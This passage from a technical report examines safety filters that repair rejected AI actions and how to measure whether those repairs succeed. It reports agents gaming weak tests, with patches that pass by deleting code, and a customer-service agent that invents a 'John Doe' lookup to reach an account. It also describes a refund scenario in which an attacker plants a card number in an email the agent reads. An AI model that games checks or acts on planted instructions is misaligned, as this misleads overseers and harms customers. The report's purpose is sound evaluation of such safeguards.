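When an action has several components, the signal disappears only in the direction of the correction. Take the two suppliers from earlier, whose payments may total at most 2, so that *w* = (1, 1). Differentiating the projection formula shows that, for a proposal over the limit, a small change *v* in the proposal changes the repaired payments by

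*v* − ((*w*·*v*)/(*w*·*w*)) *w*

If the agent raises both payments equally, *v* is a multiple of (1, 1) and the result is zero. If it shifts money from one supplier to the other, *w*·*v* is zero and the result is *v*, unchanged.

Now suppose the best payments are 0.5 each and the agent proposes (3, 1), which the safeguard repairs to (2, 0). Training moves money from the larger payment to the smaller one until the proposal is (2, 2) and the repair is (1, 1). The agent would now do better by paying both suppliers less, but a small equal cut to the proposal leaves the repair at (1, 1). Training therefore stops with each supplier getting twice the best amount.

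A second rule can make this worse. If the smaller supplier must receive at least 1 unit, (3, 1) and every proposal close to it have the same repair, (1, 1), so the gradient is zero in every direction.

With a perfect critic, the environment design would have the same problem, because the critic would give *d* the same score as *G*(*d*). But a real critic is an approximation and is rarely perfectly flat. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that its errors can leave enough slope to learn from. Aliasing therefore does more damage when the repair is inside the policy, because the zero gradient then comes from the repair's own derivative and errors in the critic can't remove it.

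### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy in the environment design is to subtract *c*‖*d* − *G*(*d*)‖² from the reward, a penalty proportional to the squared drift. With *c* = 1, the penalty is 129,600 for a proposal of 400 and 128,881 for a proposal of 399, so the agent again has a reason to propose less.

A reward penalty doesn't solve the problem when the repair is inside the policy, because the gradient still has to pass through the repair. Designers instead add the squared drift directly to the loss that the policy minimises. This *drift loss* pulls rejected proposals only as far as the edge of the admissible set, so it would move the proposal (2, 2) toward (1, 1) but not on to (0.5, 0.5). It also doesn't account for corrections that the action will make necessary later. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that predicts all the penalties that will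 follow a proposal. Its gradient bypasses the repair, so it can move proposals into the interior of the set.

They compared these designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return with TD3 over seven training runs. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four penalty weights. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better.

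| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, drift loss | Policy, penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the repair inside the policy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks, and several training runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, this design did at least as well as the penalised environment design on every task, according to the researchers' statistical tests. However, choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes every remedy look better than it is. The results also varied widely, and in the obstacle task the standard deviations were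 about as large as the differences between designs. Training with the repair inside the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because each update required differentiating through an optimisation problem. Markgraf and colleagues therefore regard the plain environment design as a strong starting point, particularly where a penalty is hard to tune.

A badly chosen penalty can do more harm than aliasing. In the pendulum task, the TD3 learner in the environment design already needed almost no corrections, and the heaviest penalty lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

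In the obstacle task, the best route runs close to the obstacles. With A2C, the same penalty weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per run, even though the penalty is meant to reduce corrections.

But training without a remedy can also greatly reduce return. On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy had a return of −177 and 170 corrections per run. With the best drift loss, its return was −7.1.

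### Replacing or masking instead

Researchers noticed the weakness of plain projection before they had a theory of it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared projection with two other ways of keeping a learner safe. *Replacement* swaps a rejected action for a random safe action or a fixed fallback, regardless of which action the learner proposed. *Masking* lets the learner choose only from safe actions.

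The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. All three methods kept every run safe. On the quadrotor, which showed the differences more clearly, random replacement had the highest average return and intervened least. Plain projection did significantly worse.

Exploration probably explains part of this. If an untrained payments agent proposes amounts spread evenly between 0 and 400, projection turns 90% of them into payments of exactly 40, the largest admissible payment. Random replacement spreads the same 90% between 0 and 40, so the agent gets more data on the results of smaller payments, such as 30.

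Krasowski and colleagues also varied what the learner records after a correction. It can record the proposal of 400 or the payment of 40 that earned the reward. Recording the payment is accurate, but some algorithms can learn only from actions their own policy chose. In the experiments, recording the payment helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Recording the proposal together with a penalty worked best for both methods and outperformed the average learner without a safeguard.

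This comparison is weak evidence against minimal repair. Both tasks involved holding a safe, steady position, so staying away from the edge of the safe set did not hurt performance. In a task where the best action lies on that edge, such as passing close to an obstacle, projection could have an advantage because it concentrates actions there. The result for masking is also hard to generalise, because the tested version had to approximate the safe actions with a box centred on the middle of the action range, which can exclude many safe actions.

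### What a perfect filter guarantees

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a safety filter need not lower the best performance an AI can reach. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which keeps the system in the safe set and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. Suppose an AI learns behind such a filter and later runs behind the same one. Then:

- It never leaves the safe set, even during training.
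- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, if its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
- If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible behind the filter, the actions that run are within ε of the best policy that is always safe.

The proof of the last point is short. Let *V*(*s*) be the best return from situation *s* with the filter in place, *r* the reward, and γ the factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Then

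*V*(*s*) = max over all *d* of [*r*(*s*, *G*(*d*, *s*)) + γ E *V*(*s*′)]

where *s*′ is the situation after the filtered action and E denotes the average over chance. Every output of the filter is a safe action. Every safe action is also an output, because the filter leaves it unchanged. Searching over all proposals is therefore the same as searching over all safe actions, and the equation becomes the one for the best always-safe policy. With bounded rewards it has only one solution, so the two best returns are equal.

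This argument also holds for filters that do not pick the nearest safe action. The optimum is the same whether the filter reduces excessive payments to 40 or to zero, because an AI that has learned to propose 30 never triggers it. If the AI learns to propose the best permitted action itself, choosing the nearest action no longer causes the loss of task value described earlier.

The argument depends on strict assumptions. Training must start inside the safe set, and the rewards, the environment's behaviour and the filter must not change over time. The filter must also use the largest possible safe set. If an engineer has replaced that set with a smaller convex one, the argument guarantees only the best performance within the smaller set.

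This theorem concerns which policies are optimal, and action aliasing can still keep training from finding them. In the payment example, paying 30 is still the best policy behind the filter, as the theorem implies. An algorithm that keeps trying every amount will find it. An algorithm that starts at 400 and follows a flat critic will not, and the theorem does not cover that algorithm because it has not explored enough. The penalties address this problem.

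The theorem also doesn't constrain what the agent proposes. If the best payment were 60, the best permitted payment would be 40, and an agent that always proposed 400 would be optimal with the filter in place, because the filter would replace each proposal with 40.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a target among pillars or drive fast round a circle inside four walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then come to a stop. Otherwise it ran the fallback. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. Returns at least matched those of an unfiltered learner and were clearly higher in the circle task, perhaps because the filter prevented crashes that taught the learner little. Another filter, which relied only on a learned safety score, allowed some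 violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show that the approach can work with approximate filters but do not confirm the theorem.

Stricter filters can reduce performance. The method of Eisele and colleagues learns one linear rule per situation. It starts with a cautious filter and retrains it as data accumulates, so the filter gradually permits more actions. A similar learner with no safety mechanism failed far more often but consistently achieved higher returns. On a simulated walking robot, the filtered method's performance stopped improving early, and the researchers name exploration in such complex systems as a limitation.

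### When the filter is removed or fails

An agent that has learned to propose paying 400 pays 40 while the safeguard works, but 400 if someone switches it off. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this kind of reliance on a safeguard using a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, but its position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. The return, which had a maximum of 250, measured only how closely the drone followed the path.

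They trained some policies without a filter and others behind one that made the smallest correction, and then flew them all with the filter on and off:

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 |
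| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy trained with a penalty of 1 had the best return with the filter on but could barely follow the path with it off. A designer who tested only the complete system would have chosen this policy and missed the problem. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the return by about 3 points with the filter on and removed the average loss with it off. Some failures are not visible in the averages, however, because the return with the filter off had a standard deviation of 50 at that penalty.

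A policy can earn a high return with the filter off and still fly unsafely. Every group of policies broke the limits without it, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter on even after training with penalties, which teach a policy to need fewer corrections but don't guarantee that it will need none.

Training without a filter avoids this reliance, but the drone policies trained that way with no penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for those trained with the filter. The filter allowed those few violations because the researchers had softened its limits. The full filtered method, which also started each run from a safe position, needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, though each step took about five times as long to compute. On a real drone, where a violation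 can cause a crash, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375 and the best one trained without it scored 312.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports that training behind a filter helped controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. A reward for stability could not replace the filter. The filtered controllers needed 1.3 to 1.8 times fewer commands per run, while those without a filter earned much lower rewards at each step.

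Filters can also fail briefly, for example when a solver misses its deadline and the software lets the proposal through. How much this matters depends on what the AI has learned to propose. If the spending limit is 40 units and the filter misses one payment, an agent that proposes 41 overspends by 1 unit and an agent that proposes 400 overspends by 360. While the filter works, both agents pay 40, so only a record of their proposals shows the difference. Software that runs a fallback when the filter fails would prevent the overspending in both cases.

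A change in the rules can have the same effect as a failure. If a company trains an agent behind a limit of 40 and later raises the limit to 500, an agent that has learned to propose 400 will start paying 400, which the new rules permit. The penalty for corrections would have reduced this risk by teaching the agent to stay near the old limit. Retraining after each change of limit would be safer, because the agent was never trained on the consequences of payments above 40.

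These experiments all trained controllers for machines or buildings, mostly in simulation. A language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning behind a repairing safeguard could come to rely on repairs in the same way, because aliasing occurs whenever different proposals earn the same reward. Telling the agent about each repair would let it distinguish a proposal of 41 from one of 400, but it would have no reason to prefer 41 unless the reward also changed.

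## Measuring how often correction succeeds

If a developer reports that a safeguard successfully repairs 95% of rejected actions, "successfully" could mean at least five things: the safeguard found a repair, the repair passed the checker, no harm followed, the repair did what the user wanted, or the whole task ended safely and correctly. One system can score very differently on these measures, partly because they often have different denominators.

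### One system, five success rates

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and makes one important proposal in each (all numbers here are invented). The checker accepts 800 proposals, which run unchanged, and rejects 200. The safeguard's fast approximate method suggests a repair for 150 of the rejected proposals, and the checker accepts 120 of those repairs. The safeguard runs these 120 and ends the other 80 tasks.

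Of the 120 repaired actions, 6 cause harm and only 66 do what the user wanted. Three of those 66 are among the 6 harmful actions, and another 9 belong to tasks that fail later for unrelated reasons, so 54 tasks end safely and correctly after a repair.

| Meaning of success | Count | Usual denominator | Rate | Share of the 200 rejected proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguard found a repair | 150 | 200 rejected proposals | 75% | 75% |
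| The repair passed the checker | 120 | 150 repairs found | 80% | 60% |
| No harm followed | 114 | 120 repairs run | 95% | 57% |
| The repair met the user's purpose | 66 | 120 repairs run | 55% | 33% |
| The task ended safely and correctly | 54 | 200 tasks with a rejected proposal | 27% | 27% |

Every rate in the table is accurate, so a developer could truthfully advertise the 95%, but the last column is more informative because all its rates have the same denominator. The denominator also matters for LEANGUARD's argument search, which repaired 34.9% of the denials that new arguments could fix but only 5.5% of all denials.

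A developer can also raise the 95% by attempting fewer repairs. If the safeguard ran only the 40 easiest repairs and one caused harm, its harmless rate would be 97.5%, but it would help far fewer users. A report of the rate among completed repairs should therefore include the number of rejected proposals.

Someone deciding whether to use this system cares about the success rate across all 1,000 tasks. Suppose 720 of the 800 tasks with an accepted proposal ended safely and correctly. Adding the 54 repaired tasks gives 774, or 77.4%. The repaired tasks make up 5.4 percentage points of that, but some might have succeeded without repair. If the agent would have completed 40 of the other 200 tasks by trying something else after a plain refusal, the repairs gained only 14 tasks, or 1.4 points. The developer can't learn this from the repair log and has to run the same tasks with a safeguard that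 only blocks.

### Why a checker can't grade its own repairs

An exact repair passes the checker by definition. Checking that the pass rate is 100% is a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show whether the rules are right. In the earlier example of a spending limit mistyped as 4,000, every payment the safeguard reduced to 4,000 would count as a success.

The more candidate repairs a safeguard tries, the more likely its checker is to accept a harmful one. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 2% of harmful actions, and the safeguard tries 32 candidates that are all harmful. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. This is only an illustration, because real errors are rarely independent and some candidates are usually harmless. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes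 the same effect in software repair, where generating more candidate fixes raises the chance of finding a valid one, but also the chance of finding one that exploits an incomplete test.

A better measure is whether the outcome of the action meets requirements that the safeguard did not apply. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents such a measure for agents that manage computer systems. In its tests, a record changes after the agent reads it but before the action takes effect. For example, an agent sees that a saved copy of data has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. In the meantime, someone may add a harmless audit note to the record, or the validation may fail.

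One of Zheng and colleagues' guards rechecks the relevant facts at the moment of the write. A separate program then reads the database's log and final state and checks the result against its own table of requirements. In 3,520 decisions under conditions the guard's rules covered, the guard allowed no unsafe writes, which the separate program confirmed. The researchers then added five hazards the rules did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use. The guard allowed the unsafe action in all 20 trials of each hazard. Its own records would have shown these 100 approvals as correct, but the separate program flagged every one.

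This separation has limits because Zheng and colleagues wrote both the guard and the separate program for the same tasks. The program could flag the five hazards only because they had thought of them, and both checks would miss a hazard that nobody anticipated. For a deployed agent, complaints, refunds and reversed transactions may therefore reveal problems that no written requirement covers.

Wu and colleagues also separate several kinds of independence that evaluators tend to treat as one. A system can't tailor its repair to a test that is hidden until the repair has been chosen. But if the same language model wrote both the repair and the test, both may be based on the same misreading of the request. An evaluator should report who or what wrote each test, and when the system could see it.

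### Patches that pass their tests

Researchers in automatic program repair have years of data on this problem. Their systems generate patches for faulty software and accept those that pass a set of tests, which serve as the checker.

GenProg's developers had reported that the system fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output on the original tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without an error code. The other 18 defects each had a patch that gave the right output, but only 2 had a correct patch. The success rate was therefore 52% as originally reported, 17% when a patch had to give the right output on the tests, and 2% when it had to be correct.

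Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program, which removed useful functions along with the faulty behaviour. Some patches created new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases. When they reran GenProg with corrected scripts and tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches.

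A safeguard that minimises edits could easily do the same, because removing the offending part of a tool call is often a small change that satisfies the rules. It would have a high pass rate even if it made edits like the one in the earlier example, where the safeguard dropped the copying step and kept the deletion.

AI-written patches are much better than GenProg's, but their benchmark scores are still too high. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed each issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each AI patch from the human one, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches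 behaved differently.

A patch that behaves differently from the human patch can still be correct. When the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, they judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. Counting every difference from the human patch as an error would have greatly overstated the problem. Similarly, a repaired tool call can be right without matching a benchmark's answer key.

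Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found more errors by generating deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then writing new tests to reject them. In one issue, a program had to convert a password to text before using it. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 AI patches passed without the conversion. Across the top 30 systems, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, so weak tests can change rankings as well as inflate scores.

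People can also judge the patches, but their judgements need a baseline. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The study concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. But the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this; otherwise, some of the reviewers' strictness would have looked like AI failure. Some rejections also concerned style, and the AI systems had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would.

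These patches came mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because of contamination (models may have seen SWE-bench Verified's material during training). But SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests, which Yu and colleagues strengthened for a similar share of tasks.

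Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured the checks themselves. They studied programs that still run after a software update but give different results, such as printing "3" where they used to print "Priority.HIGH". For each task they listed a fixed menu of possible repairs and ran every one, so they knew which were correct. They sort each attempt into one of four outcomes:

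| | The repair is correct | The repair is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The check releases it | Correct completion | False acceptance |
| The check blocks it | False rejection | Safe non-release |

A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the notes published with the update, cut this to 6.5%. The check still blocked only 1% of correct repairs. Tests that the repairing model wrote for itself helped less.

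The extra input worked less well when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. It cut the share of wrong programs released from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, a newer commercial model. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch, so a check that works well on one model's mistakes may not work on another's.

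The 41% is the share of wrong repairs that the check releases, but a user would probably rather know what share of released repairs are wrong. That depends on what share of all repairs are correct. Suppose a check releases 41% of wrong repairs and 99% of correct ones. If 900 of 1,000 repairs are correct, it releases 891 correct and 41 wrong ones, so 4.4% of released repairs are wrong. If only 500 are correct, it releases 495 correct and 205 wrong ones, so 29% are wrong. An evaluator should report how many correct and wrong repairs were released, and how many of each were withheld, so that readers can calculate either rate.

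### Miller's simulation

Miller tested the three-branch rule from the start of this report in a multi-agent simulation designed with ships in mind. The rules covered collisions, forbidden zones, the limits of the machinery, and shared requirements such as minimum separation. Miller compared three ways of handling the AI's proposals. The first ran every proposal. The second, called gating, ran admissible proposals and replaced the others with a conservative fallback. The third, projection, replaced inadmissible proposals with the nearest admissible action it could compute.

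The violation rate is the share of time steps in which the executed action broke at least one hard rule. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Violation rate | Mean drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gating with a fallback | 0.033 (0 to 0.100) | 10.37 (9.34 to 11.37) |
| Projection | 0.832 (0.815 to 0.847) | 12.74 (11.61 to 13.77) |

In the direct comparison, projection did worse than gating on both measures, breaking a rule about 25 times as often and changing the proposals more. Yet the abstract of the published article ranks projection above gating: "Projection-based repair consistently outperforms approval-only strategies". The abstract of Miller's preprint, posted about six weeks earlier, credits gating with near-complete compliance, which matches the results. The published abstract also mentions near-complete compliance "in structured regimes".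 This may refer to a separate test on a fixed set of benchmark situations, in which projection caused no violations and had a mean drift of only 0.033.

An admissible action breaks no rule, so the violation rate shows that the software usually did not find the nearest one. Besides the approximate solvers and non-convex sets mentioned earlier, Miller blames rules that link several agents, and suggests combining projection with a fallback. A simple version would check each repaired action before running it and use the fallback if the action failed the check, which would have happened often in this simulation.

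The drift figures are harder to explain. By definition, the drift of an exact repair is the smallest distance from the proposal *d* to any admissible action. If the fallback *f*(*s*) is admissible, it is one of the actions in that comparison, so

Δ(*G*(*d*, *s*), *d*) ≤ Δ(*f*(*s*), *d*)

In any given state, then, an exact repair can't drift further than an admissible fallback. Several things could still make its average drift larger:

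- **The two methods visited different states.** Suppose the fallback stops a ship at a cost of 100 units of drift, and the AI's next nine proposals are admissible. The mean drift over ten steps is 10. If projection instead lets the ship slide along the edge of a forbidden zone, it may have to correct every proposal by 12, for a mean of 12. In the first state projection changed the proposal far less, but it then had to keep correcting. Miller's discussion supports this explanation, noting that gating made large, isolated changes while projection spread its changes over time.
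- **The repair was not exact.** A solver that stops early may return an action that is neither admissible nor close to the proposal. Errors don't always increase drift, however, because an inadmissible action can be closer to the proposal than any admissible one.
- **The repair was minimising something else as well.** Miller's repair treats some preferences, such as smooth movement, as secondary goals. An action that satisfies them may be further from the proposal.
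- **The fallback itself was sometimes inadmissible.** The inequality doesn't apply in those states, but gating's low violation rate suggests that there were few of them.

A developer can separate these explanations by recording a set of states and proposals and applying both methods to each one. If projection drifts further than an admissible fallback on the same proposal, by the same measure of distance, the repair is not exact. This test can run automatically on every logged proposal. If projection drifts less in every recorded state but more on average in full runs, the gap arises because the two methods encounter different states.

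The AI broke a rule at every step when it had no safeguard, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the safeguards affect an AI that usually behaves well. The result for gating may also come from very few runs. A rate of 0.033 with an interval from 0 to 0.100 is what 30 runs would give if the AI broke a rule at every step of one run and never in the other 29. If that happened, the important question is what went wrong in that run.

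### The safe success rate and the "verifier tax"

Counting violations per action does not show how many tasks an agent completes safely. If each action in a 20-step task has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, 18% of tasks will contain at least one violation. The *safe success rate* therefore scores whole tasks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define it as

SSR = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ)

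Here *n* is the number of tasks, *R*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* ended with the correct result and 0 otherwise, and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the task and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can't calculate the safe success rate from the overall success and violation rates alone. If half of all tasks succeed and half contain a violation, the safe success rate could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the successful tasks contain a violation.

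Sah and colleagues used this measure to test agents in simulated customer service, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. They compared three designs, each with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the first design, the agent acted directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed action. The third also gave the verifier the company's written rules. Each combination of model and design attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

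When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action. After three rejections in one turn, the system ran the last proposal anyway, so the verifier did not strictly block actions. The system did this in only 28 runs, and simulating a strict block for those runs barely changed the results.

The study's best-known result is that the verifier stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, while the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The 94% is a share of proposals and comes from one model on the retail tasks. The table compares the first and third designs:

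| | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier. Adding one did not turn safe successes into failures, and the rate rose slightly in three of the four rows. The measured "tax" was extra computation, as the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues call the gap between stopping bad actions and completing tasks safely the most consequential single-study finding in their survey, but they rate its certainty as very low because nobody has independently replicated it.

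The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the low safe success rate. With GPT-OSS-20B and the verifier that had the rules, 97% of successful retail runs contained a violation. If the verifier missed only 6% of violations, the agent would have to propose about 17 for one to get through on average. That is implausible in conversations of at most 15 turns, since the agent rarely needed more than one revision.

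The verifier and the researchers' later audit probably counted different things. Most violations in the audit were identifiers that the agent had invented. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it would presumably have approved this lookup too. If so, the 94% excludes the most common violation because it relies on the verifier's own judgments.

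The audit may also have erred in the other direction, by counting legitimate actions as violations. Its definition of a violation includes any identifier the agent had not retrieved from the system. Read literally, that includes an order number the customer supplied.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to recover after a rejection, but their agents completed only 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, compared with 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors. The runs with rejections may also have been harder to begin with. Stronger models do far better. In the Agent-C evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks without a violation.

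A refusal can also be the right result. In one airline run, a customer wanted a full refund and claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier, but the booking was more than a day old and did not qualify. The verifier stopped the cancellation, and the agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark correctly counted this as a success, but an evaluator who counted only repaired calls would have missed it.

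### A protocol for testing repairs

A test of a repairing safeguard should run the same tasks under several conditions, with the same model and the same rules. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Compare repair with | Question |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguard, in a simulation | How much harm does the safeguard prevent, and how much useful work does it cost? |
| Blocking, with no retry | Does running a substitute achieve more than refusing? |
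| A fixed fallback | Does staying close to the proposal help? |
| Blocking, then a retry | Could the agent have found a correction itself? |

The evaluator has to specify the message the agent receives in the retry condition, because the wording affects how often agents repeat the unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues studied what agents did after a guard had blocked a write that was no longer safe. Of the agents told only that the record had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of it, 48.2% tried the unsafe write again. Of those told which condition had failed and given the current value, 1.6% did. A vague retry message would therefore make repair look better than it is.

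The evaluator should replay recorded proposals through every method to compare how the methods treat the same decision, and run complete tasks to see what happens afterwards, including later repairs, loops and recoveries. The results for complete tasks should separate safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, because the safe success rate alone scores both a refusal and a deleted database as zero. Runs that the safeguard ends early must stay in the denominator. The stop-only guard in the driving test looked so safe because those runs were left out.

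The evaluator also needs to count unnecessary repairs. A safeguard that follows its own rules exactly never changes a proposal they permit, so an independent reviewer has to decide which of the changed proposals were acceptable. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards. The first blocked a write if anything in the database had changed, the second if the record had changed, and the third only if a relevant fact had changed. None allowed an unsafe write under the conditions that the rules covered, so the guards would have scored the same on a test that counted only unsafe writes. But they blocked 100%, 80% and 0%, respectively, of the writes that were still safe after a change, and safely completed 29%, 38% and 74% of all decisions.

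A violation rate also does not measure severity. Suppose one safeguard allows 1 unit of overspending in each of ten tasks, and another allows 4,000 units in a single task. The second has the lower violation rate but results in much more damage. The evaluator should report the total loss and the largest loss, in units that matter to the people affected.

Human reviewers should not know which method produced an outcome. Their cases should include some actions already known to be good, as METR's did, so that the evaluator can measure the reviewers' error rate. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases in a separate category, since forcing each one into "correct" or "incorrect" hides disagreement.

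Each rate needs a confidence interval, even when it is zero. Suppose someone reviewed all 88 of LEANGUARD's repairs and found none that would have caused harm. If the true rate of harm were *p* and the repairs were independent, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/88, or 3.4%. So 88 harmless repairs would not rule out harm in one repair out of 30. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same approximate limit for other sample sizes, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

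Even 3.4% would be too optimistic here, because the 88 repairs are not independent. Of these, 64 apply the same refund rule, so a mistake in that rule could affect all 64. Zheng and colleagues account for this kind of dependence by resampling whole groups of similar tasks when they calculate their intervals. An evaluator with a limited budget should usually add more kinds of task before more repetitions, because repeating the same few tasks thousands of times would narrow an ordinary interval without showing how the safeguard handles a new kind of task.

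## Choosing between repairing, blocking, asking and falling back

Suppose a customer has returned a pair of headphones and an online shop owes them $80. The shop's agent proposes to send the money to a card ending in 7731. The shop permits refunds only to cards on the customer's account, and this card is not on it.

A safeguard could repair the call by refunding the card the customer paid with, which ends in 2204. It could block the refund and let the agent try something else. It could ask someone to approve a change. Or it could run a fallback, such as saving the refund as a draft for an employee. The best response depends on why the card is wrong:

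| Why the card is wrong | Repair | Block | Ask in the chat | Draft for an employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model picked the wrong card | Correct refund at once | Refund delayed | Correct refund after one question | Correct refund after a review |
| The customer has closed card 2204 | Money goes to a closed card | Customer gets no refund | Customer explains but can't waive the rule | Employee can verify the new card |
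| An attacker planted the number in an email the agent read | Correct refund, but nobody may notice the attack | No loss, refund delayed | Customer rejects the strange card | Employee may notice the attack |
| A thief has taken over the account | Real customer gets the money | No loss, refund delayed | Thief answers the question | Employee may notice the thief |

The proposal and the broken rule are the same in every row, so the safeguard can't distinguish these cases. The shop has to choose a response in advance, based on how common each cause is and how bad each mistake would be.

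### When to repair

Suppose a question costs the shop and the customer $1 worth of time, and a misdirected refund costs $40 to sort out. If a repair is wrong with probability *p*, repairing without asking costs an average of 40*p* dollars. This is less than the $1 cost of asking only if *p* is below 1/40, or 2.5%.

This comparison explains where repair works best. A trusted model of the action's effects lowers *p*, and reversible effects make a wrong repair less harmful. Frequent decisions make asking less practical, since nobody can approve a robot's movements 20 times a second. Numerical actions help because a slightly smaller number often serves nearly the same purpose. A refund has few of these advantages, partly because the choice of card can't be adjusted slightly the way a number can.

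Su, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefits and harms of repair by experiment in *BRIDGE*. Their system repairs messages between AI agents working as a team, for example when a message leaves out a fact the next agent needs. It does not repair rule-breaking actions, but a safeguard could use the same method to decide when to act.

They planted faults in messages from recorded runs and let the team finish each task twice, once with a repair and once without. For each kind of repair, they calculated

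utility = helped − 0.25 × unchanged − 2 × harmed − 0.25 × cost

The first three terms are shares of the trials, and one repair has a cost of 1. BRIDGE makes a repair only if the repair has positive utility, was tested in at least five trials and harmed at most 5% of them. It then checks whether the repair worked, and sends the new message if it did or the original if it didn't.

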